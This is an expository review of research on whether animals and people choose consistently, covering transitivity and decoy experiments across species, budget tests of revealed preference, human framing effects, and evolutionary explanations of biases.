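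The biologist Richard Dawkins discusses a similar case in *Constraints on Perfection*. Gannets, which are large seabirds, normally lay one egg, but they can raise two chicks if an experimenter adds a second egg. The ornithologist David Lack, who held that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young, suggested that the one-egg habit evolved when food was scarcer. Dawkins accepts that Lack proposed this after the fact, but thinks it is plausible and testable. He considers the alternative, that the habit is just a failure of selection, a last resort because it gives researchers nothing to test. He quotes Lewontin himself as conceding that the alternatives to adaptation are "untestable in particular cases", although they undoubtedly operate in many.

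Nonacs and Dill make the same argument about satisficing, the idea that animals look for food that is good enough instead of the best. They say that optimal foraging theory produces many competing hypotheses that can be proved wrong, whereas no observation could refute satisficing. This is a good reason to start with optimality models, but it isn't evidence that animals are optimal, since an explanation can be hard to test and still be true.

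Dawkins also admits that faith in adaptation can stop people from doing useful experiments. In the 1960s and 1970s, Adrian Wenner doubted that honeybees use the information in one another's dances to find food. Dawkins was sure Wenner was wrong, because he thought bees would not perform such an elaborate dance for nothing. It took an experiment by James Gould to show that Wenner was wrong, and Dawkins says he would not have bothered to do it himself.

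Defenders of optimality models also reply that failures lead to better models. The starling model supports this reply, because it made a new, testable prediction about late signals that proved correct. A revision can also be convincing if it rests on separate evidence. An early model of dung flies predicted that the smallest males would copulate for much longer than they do. It assumed that a male's sperm directly pushes out the sperm already in the female's stores. Studies of the female's anatomy then showed that sperm first enters another chamber, and that the female's own movements carry it to the stores. A model that included this step predicted the copulation times of males of all sizes quite accurately, without being adjusted just to fit the small ones.

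Explanations for why animals stay in patches longer than optimal models predict have not yet passed a test of this kind. Hunger, predators and the search for mates can all make long stays worthwhile, so we can't tell from the long stays alone which of them is responsible.

Gould and Lewontin's charge is therefore wrong about particular models, since the zero-one rule and strict rate maximization have both failed. But it does apply to the general claim that animals maximize something, because biologists can always replace a failed quantity with another, such as survival or the growth of chicks, and keep assuming maximization. That assumption is a method for finding good models, and the evidence for maximization has to come from how well each model predicts what animals do.

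## Whether animals' choices are consistent

Experimenters can also test for maximization without guessing which quantity an animal maximizes. If the animal maximizes any fixed quantity, its choices among a fixed set of options should obey transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity, apart from random error.

### Circular preferences

*Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports a test of 15 bees, which chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The choices of the other 12 fit a fixed ranking.

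Gray jays, North American birds that hide food for the winter, gave a more uniform result. In Algonquin Park, Ontario, an experimenter let 12 semi-tame jays choose between two wire tubes containing raisins. The experimenter assumed that a jay feels less safe the farther it has to hop into a tube. Option a was one raisin 28 cm inside, b was two raisins at 42 cm, and c was three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair. On average, the jays chose a over b 71% of the time and b over c 82% of the time. They should therefore have strongly preferred a to c, but they chose a only 48% of the time. Three of the 12 seemed to prefer c to a, although this could be chance, given the number of tests.

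A simple rule could produce such a pattern. A jay might take the nearer food unless the other tube contains at least two and a half times as many raisins. It would then take one raisin over two farther away, and two over three farther still, but three over one. The rule does not depend on how much farther away the larger reward is. It often works well, but giving each tube a fixed value cannot reproduce these choices.

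In both experiments, the animals had to weigh one attribute against another, such as food against danger. Choices are more consistent when the options differ in only one attribute. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, tested 15 female mice in a cage with four water dispensers. The dispensers differed in how much water they gave (22, 19, 14, 6 or 0 microliters) in one experiment, and in how often they gave any in the other. The mice made nearly 600 visits a session. Their preferences showed no significant violation of transitivity, and adding a poorer third option did not change their preference between the better two. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review of research on the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, similarly reports that this single-celled organism consistently picks the better of two options that differ in one attribute,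 such as calories or light.

According to Rivalan and colleagues, experimenters have found violations of consistency almost only when options differ in more than one respect. But a test in which options differ in only one respect is easy to pass. A mouse that can tell more water from less will rank water dispensers correctly without a common scale for comparing water with, say, danger. Most of an animal's important choices need such a scale. The starlings that Monteiro and colleagues found to be consistent didn't need one, because the options differed only in delay in one experiment and only in probability in the other.

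### Circles that come from noise

Random variation in an animal's choices can make a perfectly stable ranking look circular. Suppose an animal ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the option it prefers with probability p in every pair. If an experimenter records one choice from each pair, the choices form a circle with probability

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p).

An animal that picks its preferred option in 80% of pairwise choices will choose in a circle among three options (A over B, B over C, C over A) 16% of the time, even if its ranking never changes. An animal that chooses by coin toss will do so 25% of the time and look transitive the other 75%, so some high rates of transitivity are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of a small freshwater fish, 36 of 40 females had transitive preferences among three males. Coin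 tossing would have given about 30, though the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016).

If honeybees had no preferences between the four flowers, one bee in eight, or about two in 15, would still choose in this circle by chance, in one direction or the other. The three bees that did so are therefore weak evidence of circular preferences unless each bee had clear preferences between the flowers.

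To deal with noise, researchers replace transitivity with conditions on probabilities. Let P(a,b) be the probability of choosing a over b, and suppose P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 50%.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least 50%.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

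For the average jay, these conditions require P(a,c) to be at least 50%, 71% and 82%. The observed 48% is far below the last two thresholds but only just below the first. Noise therefore can't explain the jays' choices as a whole, but the evidence that their preferences were circular is weak.

The noise in an animal's choices can depend on its condition. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, Yamada (2017) offered six marmosets, which are small monkeys, every pairing of five foods, twice each, when they were sated, moderately fed and hungry. Of all the triples that could be formed from these single choices, an average of 15.8% were circular when the monkeys were sated and 5.4% when they were hungry. The monkeys' scores for each food did not change significantly with hunger.

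Random variation is enough to explain these circles. When offered the same pair of foods twice, the monkeys switched their choice on 43% of pairs when sated and 30% when hungry. An animal with a stable ranking and the same probability q of error in every pair switches with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice its rate of circles. We would therefore expect circles in about 22% of triples when the monkeys were sated and 15% when they were hungry, which is more than Yamada found. Their circles were probably rarer because the noise was mostly between foods they liked about equally. Hunger seems to have made the monkeys choose more carefully without changing what they liked. However, there were only six monkeys, and the difference in circles between conditions is only just significant (p = 0.039).

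Pooling choices from different animals can also produce false circles. Suppose one bird ranks three foods A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's majority preferences are circular even though each bird's preferences are transitive.

In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues tested each male only once, so that sexual experience would not affect his choices. They therefore had to measure consistency across different males. They used females from ten inbred lines, so that all the females of a line were genetically identical, and gave males a choice between two females in all 45 pairings of lines, with 10 to 20 trials per pairing. Ten lines make 120 triples, of which about 30 should be circular (A preferred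 to B, B to C, and C to A) if the males choose at random. With ordinary males, about six were circular. The result held in a repeat of the experiment, in an unrelated strain, and when the males could not see the females or could not detect some of their chemical signals.

Arbuthnott and colleagues tested these choices against two opposite assumptions, that the winner of each pairing was random and that the flies were perfectly transitive. They rejected the first (p = 0.0003) but not the second (p > 0.45). Both tests are necessary because an animal's choices can be far from random and still partly circular. But with 10 to 20 trials per pairing, the data could hardly reveal small departures from transitivity. Between 43% and 53% of the triples violated the strong condition, though noise will produce many such violations even if the underlying preferences have none.

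The researchers argue that their group results reflect the preferences of individual males, since unrelated strains chose so similarly. Two strains are unlikely to contain the same mixture of males with conflicting rankings, but the similarity doesn't show that each male would choose consistently if he had to choose repeatedly. The choices also don't depend only on the males, because a female that is readier to mate is more likely to be counted as "chosen." When the researchers statistically removed the effect of females' readiness, 88% of triples were still transitive, but the adjusted preferences no longer predicted how many offspring the females produced. Even without the adjustment, the link to offspring appeared only after the researchers excluded one line of unattractive but very fertile females. The title's claim that the choices are adaptive therefore has less support than the claim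 that they are transitive.

Noise and pooling don't explain every circular preference. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, the study in which a third smell reversed worms' preference between two others, also found that worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers repeated these tests on 14 days. When they retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, those worms preferred diacetyl, so the circle didn't come from separate groups of worms with different stable rankings.

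The cause was a one-sided interaction between smells. Trimethylthiazole normally attracts the worms, but it repels them when there is enough diacetyl in the air, while trimethylthiazole in the air does not affect their attraction to diacetyl. As a result, the worms choose diacetyl over trimethylthiazole, even though they choose trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl.

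The worms' preferences were rarely circular. The researchers tested 28 options in all 378 pairings, and in over 85% the worms chose the option that attracted them more when presented alone. Of the 243 triples of different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% were fully circular. They then adjusted the doses to find a combination that reliably produced a circle, but these doses may not be typical of the worms' natural surroundings.

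### Adding a third option

Independence and regularity have failed more often than transitivity in tests with nectar. Bateson (2002) describes an experiment by Hurly and Oseen in which rufous hummingbirds chose between artificial flowers that differed in how much their nectar content varied. The birds preferred the less variable kind when they had two to choose from, but the kind with intermediate variation when they had three. All four birds that faced both situations chose the intermediate flower more often from three options than from two, which violates regularity.

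In a later experiment, Bateson, Healy and Hurly offered rufous hummingbirds flowers with different volumes and concentrations of sugar solution. The "target" flower gave 15 microliters of a 40% solution and the "competitor" gave 45 microliters of a 30% solution. Adding a "decoy" with 10 microliters of a 35% solution significantly strengthened the birds' preference for the competitor over the target. People typically tend to choose an option more often when a decoy is added that is worse than that option in every respect, but not worse than the alternative in every respect. The hummingbirds' decoy was worse than the target in both volume and concentration but more concentrated than the competitor, so it should have helped the target. The birds' shift toward the competitor was therefore probably not the human decoy effect.

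Researchers have reported that a third option affects choices in other species too. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees* (2002) covers honeybees and gray jays. In *Bees have irrational biases when choosing which flowers to feed on*, the biologist Hemingway describes her experiment on bumblebees, in which adding a flower with a low reward made the intermediate flower look relatively better to them. Slime molds have no brain, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments by Latty and Beekman in which adding a lower-quality food changed the slime mold's preference between two better ones.

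### Hunger as a hidden cause

Experimenters can tell people what their options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them many times. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that in foraging experiments this training also feeds the animal. Adding a third option may therefore change how hungry the animal is when it chooses. A bird whose preferences change as it fills up isn't inconsistent, any more than a person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterward.

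They tested this explanation on starlings. Two "focal" options were always available in training, along with one of two decoys. Each trial began 60 seconds after the previous one ended.

| Option | Units of food | Wait in seconds | Food per second of waiting | Food per minute, including the 60-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large focal option | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Small focal option | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
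| Rich decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Poor decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The wait for food strongly predicts starlings' preferences, and by that measure alone both decoys look inferior. But over a whole session, the rich decoy provides four times as much food as the poor one, so birds that train with it are less hungry.

The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate the decoys' effect on intake. Starlings that got less extra food preferred the large option more strongly (p = 0.008), so a difference in hunger was enough to change their preference.

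They then trained two groups of six birds with decoys. In one group, the decoys could affect how much the birds ate. These birds also tended to prefer the large option more strongly with the poor decoy (p = 0.06), and the difference grew during a session. They seemed to violate regularity as well, since the small option's share was higher in three-way choices with the rich decoy than in two-way choices after training with the poor one (p = 0.049). In the other group, the researchers equalized intake with extra food, and the violations disappeared.

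Both groups of birds also made some choices with the decoy and others without it during the same period of training, and were equally well fed for both. The decoy didn't significantly change their preference between the focal options. If starlings valued each option by comparing it with the others on offer, the decoy should have changed that preference.

Two of the main results are close to the usual threshold for significance, and six birds are too few to rule out a small decoy effect. But the experiment without decoys doesn't depend on those results, and hunger explains the four comparisons together better than a bias in how the birds compare options does.

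Hunger could also explain the hummingbirds' behavior. The net energy gain was 82 joules per second from the target, 92 from the competitor and 60 from the decoy. If a bird spent a fifth of its feeding time on the decoy and divided the rest equally, its gain would fall from about 87 without the decoy to 81, leaving it hungrier. A hungrier bird has more reason to prefer the richest flower, which was the competitor. Hunger would therefore predict the direction of the shift, which the human decoy effect does not. Schuck-Paim and colleagues offer this explanation as a possibility, since nobody measured how hungry the hummingbirds were.

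Schuck-Paim and colleagues' explanation of another experiment on gray jays is less well supported. One group of jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three at the same distance, while another group made 25 choices but got one raisin whichever tube they chose. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 cm inside a tube and three raisins 70 cm inside. The jays that had always got one raisin took the three distant raisins more often than the other group did. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that these jays had more to gain by taking a risk because they had stored only 25 raisins, compared with about 62 for the others. But when experimenters later added to jays' hoards directly, the jays tended to become more willing to accept danger for food, whereas this explanation implies they should have become less willing.

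This shows why researchers have to equalize intake, and can't just mention hunger afterward. The effect of hunger on choice is hard to predict. Schuck-Paim's hungrier starlings were more willing to wait for a larger reward, whereas hungrier animals in some other experiments were less patient. Because hunger could explain either result, it is a weak explanation until an experiment controls the animals' state.

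Hunger can't explain every violation either. The worms that chose between smells had all gone without food for about the same time, and the third smell gave them no food. Even if an animal's state is constant, its best choice can depend on what it expects to find next, as in the Bristol group's models. Equalizing how much the animals eat doesn't change that.

### Choices under a budget

Economists use a stricter test of consistency, which gives the chooser a budget and changes the prices. Suppose a rat can press a lever eight times a day. On Monday, a food pellet takes one press and a sip of juice takes two, and the rat gets two pellets and three sips. On Tuesday, a pellet takes two presses and a sip takes one, and the rat gets three pellets and two sips. It uses all eight presses each day. On Monday, it could have had Tuesday's combination for only seven presses, so its choice shows that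 it preferred Monday's. Its choice on Tuesday shows the opposite preference, because Monday's combination would then have taken only seven presses. A rat that maximized a stable utility function in which more is better could not make both choices.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that arise only through a chain of several choices. A set of choices can be represented as utility maximization if and only if it satisfies GARP. John Kagel and Raymond Battalio pioneered budget experiments on animals in the 1970s, with rats and pigeons that pressed levers or pecked keys for food and drink. The animals usually consumed less of something when it took more presses or pecks to get, as consumer theory predicts for a rise in price.

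Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied GARP to the same species of worm that had circular preferences among smells. They held single worms partly in place in a tiny channel and offered them two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. Changing the relative abundance of the bacteria served as a change in prices, since eating more of one food meant eating less of the other. The worms' choices satisfied GARP whether or not they had experience of the foods. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fit the choices well.

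A worm that always spent half its budget on each food, whatever the prices, would also satisfy GARP, without weighing the foods against each other. But the worms also learned from experience to favor the better food, which a fixed habit would not explain.

The results for smells and for foods are compatible. An odor mixture at an unusual dose may never have affected the reproduction of the worms' ancestors, whereas the choice between good and poor bacteria directly affects a worm's growth. Selection should therefore have acted more strongly against inconsistent food choices. Katzen and colleagues expected consistent food choices for much the same reason. But the two studies also used different methods, so we can't be sure that this is why their results differ.

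### Ant colonies and single ants

Individual social insects often choose inconsistently. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, a 2023 review, single workers of the wasp *Vespula germanica* first searched for food mainly by its quantity and later mainly by its location, which could make their choices intransitive.

Ant colonies can choose more consistently than single ants. *Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies and choose a new nest collectively when they have to move. Nicolis and colleagues report that, in some experiments, colonies kept the same preference when a worse nest was added to the options. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared colonies with single ants and summed up the result in the title of their 2011 paper, *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*.

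A likely reason is that most ants in a colony don't have to compare nests. A scout that has visited one nest can recruit others to it more eagerly the better it is, so the best nest gains ants fastest. A single ant that has to visit every nest may compare them attribute by attribute, and so choose inconsistently, as the jays did.

Nicolis and colleagues use a model of positive feedback to explain why colonies are less affected by a third option than slime molds are. In the model, commitment to an option grows as more individuals choose it and fades at a constant rate. If feedback is strong, a group may settle on any of several options, depending on which gets an early lead. The more options there are, the stronger the feedback must be for the best decisions, so feedback that is right for two options may be too weak for three. In one case with three options, 36% of individuals end up with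 the best option and 32% with each of the others.

Slime molds have strong feedback, because the tubes that carry protoplasm to a food source thicken as more protoplasm flows through them. *Temnothorax* ants recruit by leading one nestmate at a time, so their feedback is weak until many ants have gathered at a nest. With weak feedback, the model has only one outcome, in which the best option always has the most support. Adding an option reduces that support but doesn't change which option is ahead.

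Selection acts more strongly on a colony's consistency than on a single ant's. Workers reproduce little or not at all, so a worker's inconsistent choices reduce fitness only if they affect what the colony does. We should therefore look for maximization at the level where choices affect reproduction, which for these ants is the colony.

### The record across species

It is hard to say how often animals choose inconsistently in nature, because experimenters often design options to provoke violations. Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave their decoys the values that psychological theories predicted would have the largest effect, and the worm researchers searched for doses that produced a circle. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 paper on methods, cites analyses by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce in both human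 and animal data. It recommends that researchers who rank options from pairwise choices also report how many of their triples are circular. The main results so far are:

| Species | Rule | Result | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Transitivity | 3 of 15 bees chose in a circle | Chance, if the bees' preferences were weak |
| Gray jay | Transitivity | 12 jays chose a over b and b over c, but not a over c | A rule of thumb that compares reward sizes and usually works |
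| Mouse | Transitivity, independence, regularity | No significant violations in 15 mice | The options differed in only one respect, so the test was easy |
| Marmoset | Transitivity | Circles in 16% of triples when sated and 5% when hungry | Random error around a stable ranking |
| Convict cichlid | Transitivity | 36 of 40 females transitive | Random choice would give 30 |
| Fruit fly | Transitivity | At least 95% of triples transitive in the main tests | Group data may hide inconsistent males, and females affect who mates |
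| *C. elegans*, smells | Transitivity, independence, regularity | Clear violations for some smells, but only 3% of classified mixed triples fully circular | Doses that worms may not meet in nature |
| *C. elegans*, foods | Budget consistency | Choices satisfied GARP | A fixed habit could also pass |
| Rufous hummingbird | Independence, regularity | A third flower changed preferences | Hunger, which nobody measured |
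| Starling | Independence, regularity | Violations only when decoys changed intake | Too few birds to detect a small decoy effect |
| Slime mold | Independence | A poorer food changed the preference between better ones | Strong positive feedback, which often gives fast and accurate decisions |
| *Temnothorax* colony | Independence | Preferences stable in some experiments | Weak feedback, which may not hold in every situation |

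## Why people choose inconsistently despite selection

Hunger confounded choice experiments on starlings, but it is rarely a problem in experiments on people, who still choose inconsistently. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ in what they imply about selection.

### How inconsistent people are

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $100. A typical person might choose the first bet but value it at $8 and the second at $12. A trader can then sell this person the second bet for $12, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $8, which leaves the person $4 poorer and holding neither bet. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain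 it away in 1979, but their experiments reproduced it.

A framing effect is a change in choice that comes only from how someone describes the options. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described the options by lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options by deaths, 78% preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. The thrush in the Bristol model could defend its reversals by pointing to real differences in what it would eat next, but here the outcomes are the same. (Some psychologists reply that "200 will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400.)

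In 1969 Tversky also looked for circular preferences. He offered people a series of gambles in which each small drop in the prize came with a small rise in the chance of winning. He expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Their preferences would then form a circle, and he reported that some participants chose this way.

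Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that he showed this. One person's ranking may vary over time, and the different rankings can together produce a cycle, as the three birds' rankings did. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building each day and meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to her class. She ranks the places by distance every time, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

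Any single ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A). If a person always chooses by some ranking, even one that changes between choices, the percentages for the three preferences therefore can't add up to more than 200%. The professor's add up to exactly 200%. A colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time reaches 210%. No mixture of rankings can produce his choices, although he seems more consistent than the professor.

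Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of pooled data from earlier studies. Only four violated it significantly, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 new participants and added two sets of gambles. Each participant chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant violated the test, in two of the three sets. Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 because they seemed prone to choosing in circles, and one of them clearly violated the test.

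The test shows that most reported circular choices can occur without circular preferences. But it allows a person's ranking to change at any moment, so someone can pass it without having one stable utility function. The professor's ranking changes for a good reason, but a participant whose ranking of the same five gambles changes several times in one sitting has no such reason.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate preferences from noise. People decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so mistakes tend to be slow. The researchers count a preference for x over y as established only if, for every time limit, x was chosen at least as often as y within that limit. They reanalyzed two experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the cycles of options for which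 they could establish every preference, the preferences were circular (for example, x over y, y over z, and z over x) in an average of 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other.

One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials. The same participant chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. The three percentages add up to 215%, above Regenwetter and colleagues' limit of 200%, but with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size could easily be chance. The pattern resembles the gray jays' choices, in which they accepted two small trade-offs but not the two combined.

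The figures of 19% and 14% probably overstate how common such preferences are. Both experiments used gambles designed to study violations of transitivity, and the method could assess only 21% of the possible cycles in one experiment and 54% in the other. It also relies on observed frequencies, which are imprecise. Someone indifferent between two gambles who chooses 20 times will pick a given one 12 or more times in a quarter of cases. Some people probably do have circular preferences among gambles like these, but the evidence doesn't show that such preferences are common in other kinds of choices.

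Budget experiments measure how far people's choices are from consistent. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults on 25 budgets each. Participants divided points between two accounts at varying prices, and an even random draw decided which account paid out. Each person's score was the largest fraction to which the budgets could be shrunk so that no contradictions remained. The imaginary rat that contradicted itself with eight lever presses a day would stop with seven, so it would score 7/8, or 0.875. The Dutch average was 0.881.

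Many people did better than the rat. According to a presentation by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, the median score was 0.930. A quarter of participants scored 0.998 or more, and the lowest tenth scored 0.676 or less. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier version with 50 budgets, which is a harder test.

A person can score high for consistency and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the same account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, even though the other account often offers the same chance of the same payout at a lower price. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined data. The average fell to 0.733.

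Consistency in the experiment was also associated with wealth. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation and family structure. Further controls barely changed this. But the main analysis covered only 517 households, which reported their own wealth, and a trait such as carefulness could improve both consistency and savings.

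### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where people should choose worst |
|---|---|
| Mismatch with modern conditions | In tasks their ancestors never met, such as written gambles |
| Rules that suit natural environments | Where events are unrelated but in nature would have been connected |
| Error management | Where one kind of mistake used to cost much more than its opposite |
| Limits on computation | In complex choices, and among people with less ability or practice |
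| Biases too cheap to remove | Where mistakes hardly affect reproduction |

One possible explanation is mismatch: selection did not prepare people for numerical probabilities, which are a recent invention, whereas our ancestors could always count cases. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of the ill but wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. The problem is easier in counts: of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 8 of the 107 positives are ill. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people reason much better with such counts, as mismatch predicts. But framing still affects people's answers to the disease problem about 600 lives, which already uses counts.

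Gigerenzer argues that simple rules that use little information often do well in the environments they fit. Fawcett and colleagues apply this idea to the hot-hand belief, that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Most natural resources come in clumps. Suppose half of all bushes bear fruit, but 80% of the bushes next to a fruiting one do. A forager that searches beside its last success finds fruit 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one that searches at random. The same rule does no harm to someone guessing tosses of a fair coin, because every guess is right half the time. According to Fawcett and colleagues, experiments with computerized foraging and gambling tasks largely support the view that people expect such clumping.

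Belief in the hot hand may be less mistaken than the clumping explanation assumes. Early studies found that a player's shots were independent, but the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that the usual method was biased. If you toss a fair coin three times and record what share of the tosses right after a head are heads, the average over all sequences with such a toss is 5/12, not 1/2. A player who scores just as often after a run of hits as after a run of misses is therefore scoring more often after hits than we would expect if the shots were independent. The clumping explanation also does not easily account for roulette players who think black is due after a run of reds, since they expect the streak to end.

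A gambler who overestimates the chance of another win and bets accordingly may be maximizing expected utility with the wrong probabilities, so a false belief in streaks is not an inconsistency.

**Error management.** Opposite mistakes can reduce fitness by very different amounts. Suppose jumping away from a possible snake reduces fitness by 1 unit and staying near a real one reduces it by 100. A person should jump whenever the probability of a snake is above 1%, so up to 99 of every 100 jumps may be false alarms. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss use this reasoning to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argue that a missed opportunity would have reduced an ancestral man's fitness more than a rejection.

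Error management explains why people seem to overreact, but someone who knew the exact probability of a snake would jump just as often. The theory therefore predicts choices that are coherent given the consequences of each error. It leads to inconsistency only if the same mechanism operates in situations where those consequences differ.

Choi and colleagues point out that working out the best choice takes effort, so people may use simple rules that lead to contradictions. Their results fit this explanation. Removing the contradictions required cutting budgets by 5.1 percentage points more for older participants than for young ones, and by 2.6 points more for people with less education than for those with more. Preference reversals also fit if people pricing a gamble start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

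Difficult arithmetic is a less plausible explanation for framing effects, since turning 400 deaths among 600 people into 200 survivors takes one subtraction. But a limited nervous system could still produce them. If a nerve cell can signal only ten levels of reward, it can register every extra seed over a range of 0 to 10 seeds, but only steps of ten over a range of 0 to 100. A brain that adjusts the range to what it expects will notice finer differences, but its response to five seeds will then depend on how many it expected.

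**Biases that reduce fitness too little to be removed.** Chance also changes gene frequencies, and it can overwhelm weak selection, especially in small populations. Geneticists measure its influence using the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same effect. For humans, the usual long-term estimate is about 10,000. Selection becomes weak compared with chance when a gene variant changes fitness by less than about 1/(2 × 10,000), or 1 in 20,000.

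The threshold is gradual. By a standard formula of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 1 in 20,000 spreads to the whole population about a third as often as one that has no effect. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 in 200,000 does so 90% as often, and one that lowers it by 1 in 2,000 practically never does.

Most repeated mistakes do enough harm for selection to act against them. If reproduction were proportional to food, a forager who eats 2,500 calories a day would reach the threshold for selection by wasting 46 calories a year, about half a banana. Harm below that threshold could explain circular choices among gambles that our ancestors rarely faced, but not regular mistakes about food, danger or mates.

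Two complications strengthen the explanation. Many genes probably affect how people choose, and selection acts on each one separately. If 1,000 variants each lower fitness by 1 in 100,000, together they lower it by 1%, although each effect is below the threshold for effective selection. Helpful mutations are also easily lost while they are rare. A mutation that raised fitness by 0.1% by removing a bias would disappear by chance about 99.8% of the time, so it might have to arise hundreds of times before it spread.

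The Dutch finding that more consistent people are wealthier is some evidence against the idea that inconsistency had little effect on reproduction. Richer people often have more children in small-scale societies. If greater consistency had given our ancestors 15% more wealth, and only a thousandth of that advantage had turned into extra children, the effect would still have been three times the threshold for selection to act on it. But the study doesn't show that consistency caused the wealth, and nobody knows whether the same skill would have helped a forager.

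### Biases in other primates

If other primates share a human bias, it can't have originated in writing, money or schooling. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes an experiment in which capuchins could trade with two people who each gave an average of one and a half pieces of apple. One trader showed the monkey a single piece and half the time added a second, while the other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. The monkeys significantly preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece. They seemed to compare what they got with what they first saw, as people do.

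The capuchin researchers concluded that the monkeys were loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. In 2008, the psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues argued instead that the monkeys preferred some traders because their food came sooner. This explanation is plausible, because starlings' choices also depend strongly on delay.

Capuchins don't share every human bias. People often enjoy a product more if they believe it is expensive, but *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* reports that the monkeys don't. The same article lists loss aversion among the biases researchers have found in them. Pricing effects may therefore depend on human experience of markets, where price is often a sign of quality.

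In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, two rhesus monkeys showed another pattern seen in humans. They preferred gaining one token for certain to an even chance of gaining two, but they preferred an even chance of losing two to losing one for certain. A utility function can have a different shape for gains and losses, so this pattern is inconsistent only if the animal treats the same final outcome as a gain in one case and a loss in another.

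In *Bonobos and chimpanzees exhibit human-like framing effects*, Krupenye, Rosati and Hare (2015) had 40 apes choose between peanuts and an option that gave one or two pieces of fruit with equal chances. In the gain frame, an ape saw one piece, and the experimenter sometimes added another. In the loss frame, it saw two, and the experimenter sometimes removed one. The apes chose the fruit more often in the gain frame, whereas a simple attraction to the larger amount on display would have favored the loss frame. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that humans and other apes share some biases through common descent.

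Their description of the effect as "human-like" led to an exchange with Kanngiesser and Woike (2016), in *Framing the debate on human-like framing effects in bonobos and chimpanzees*. One issue is how closely the ape task resembles the human ones. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that experimenters frame options for people with words, but for animals by changing what the animals expect. A fair comparison would give people the apes' wordless task.

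The two frames also differ in what the ape sees. An ape that watches someone remove food may learn that this person is unreliable, so its choice might be a sensible response. The human disease problem is better evidence of inconsistency because only the wording changes between frames.

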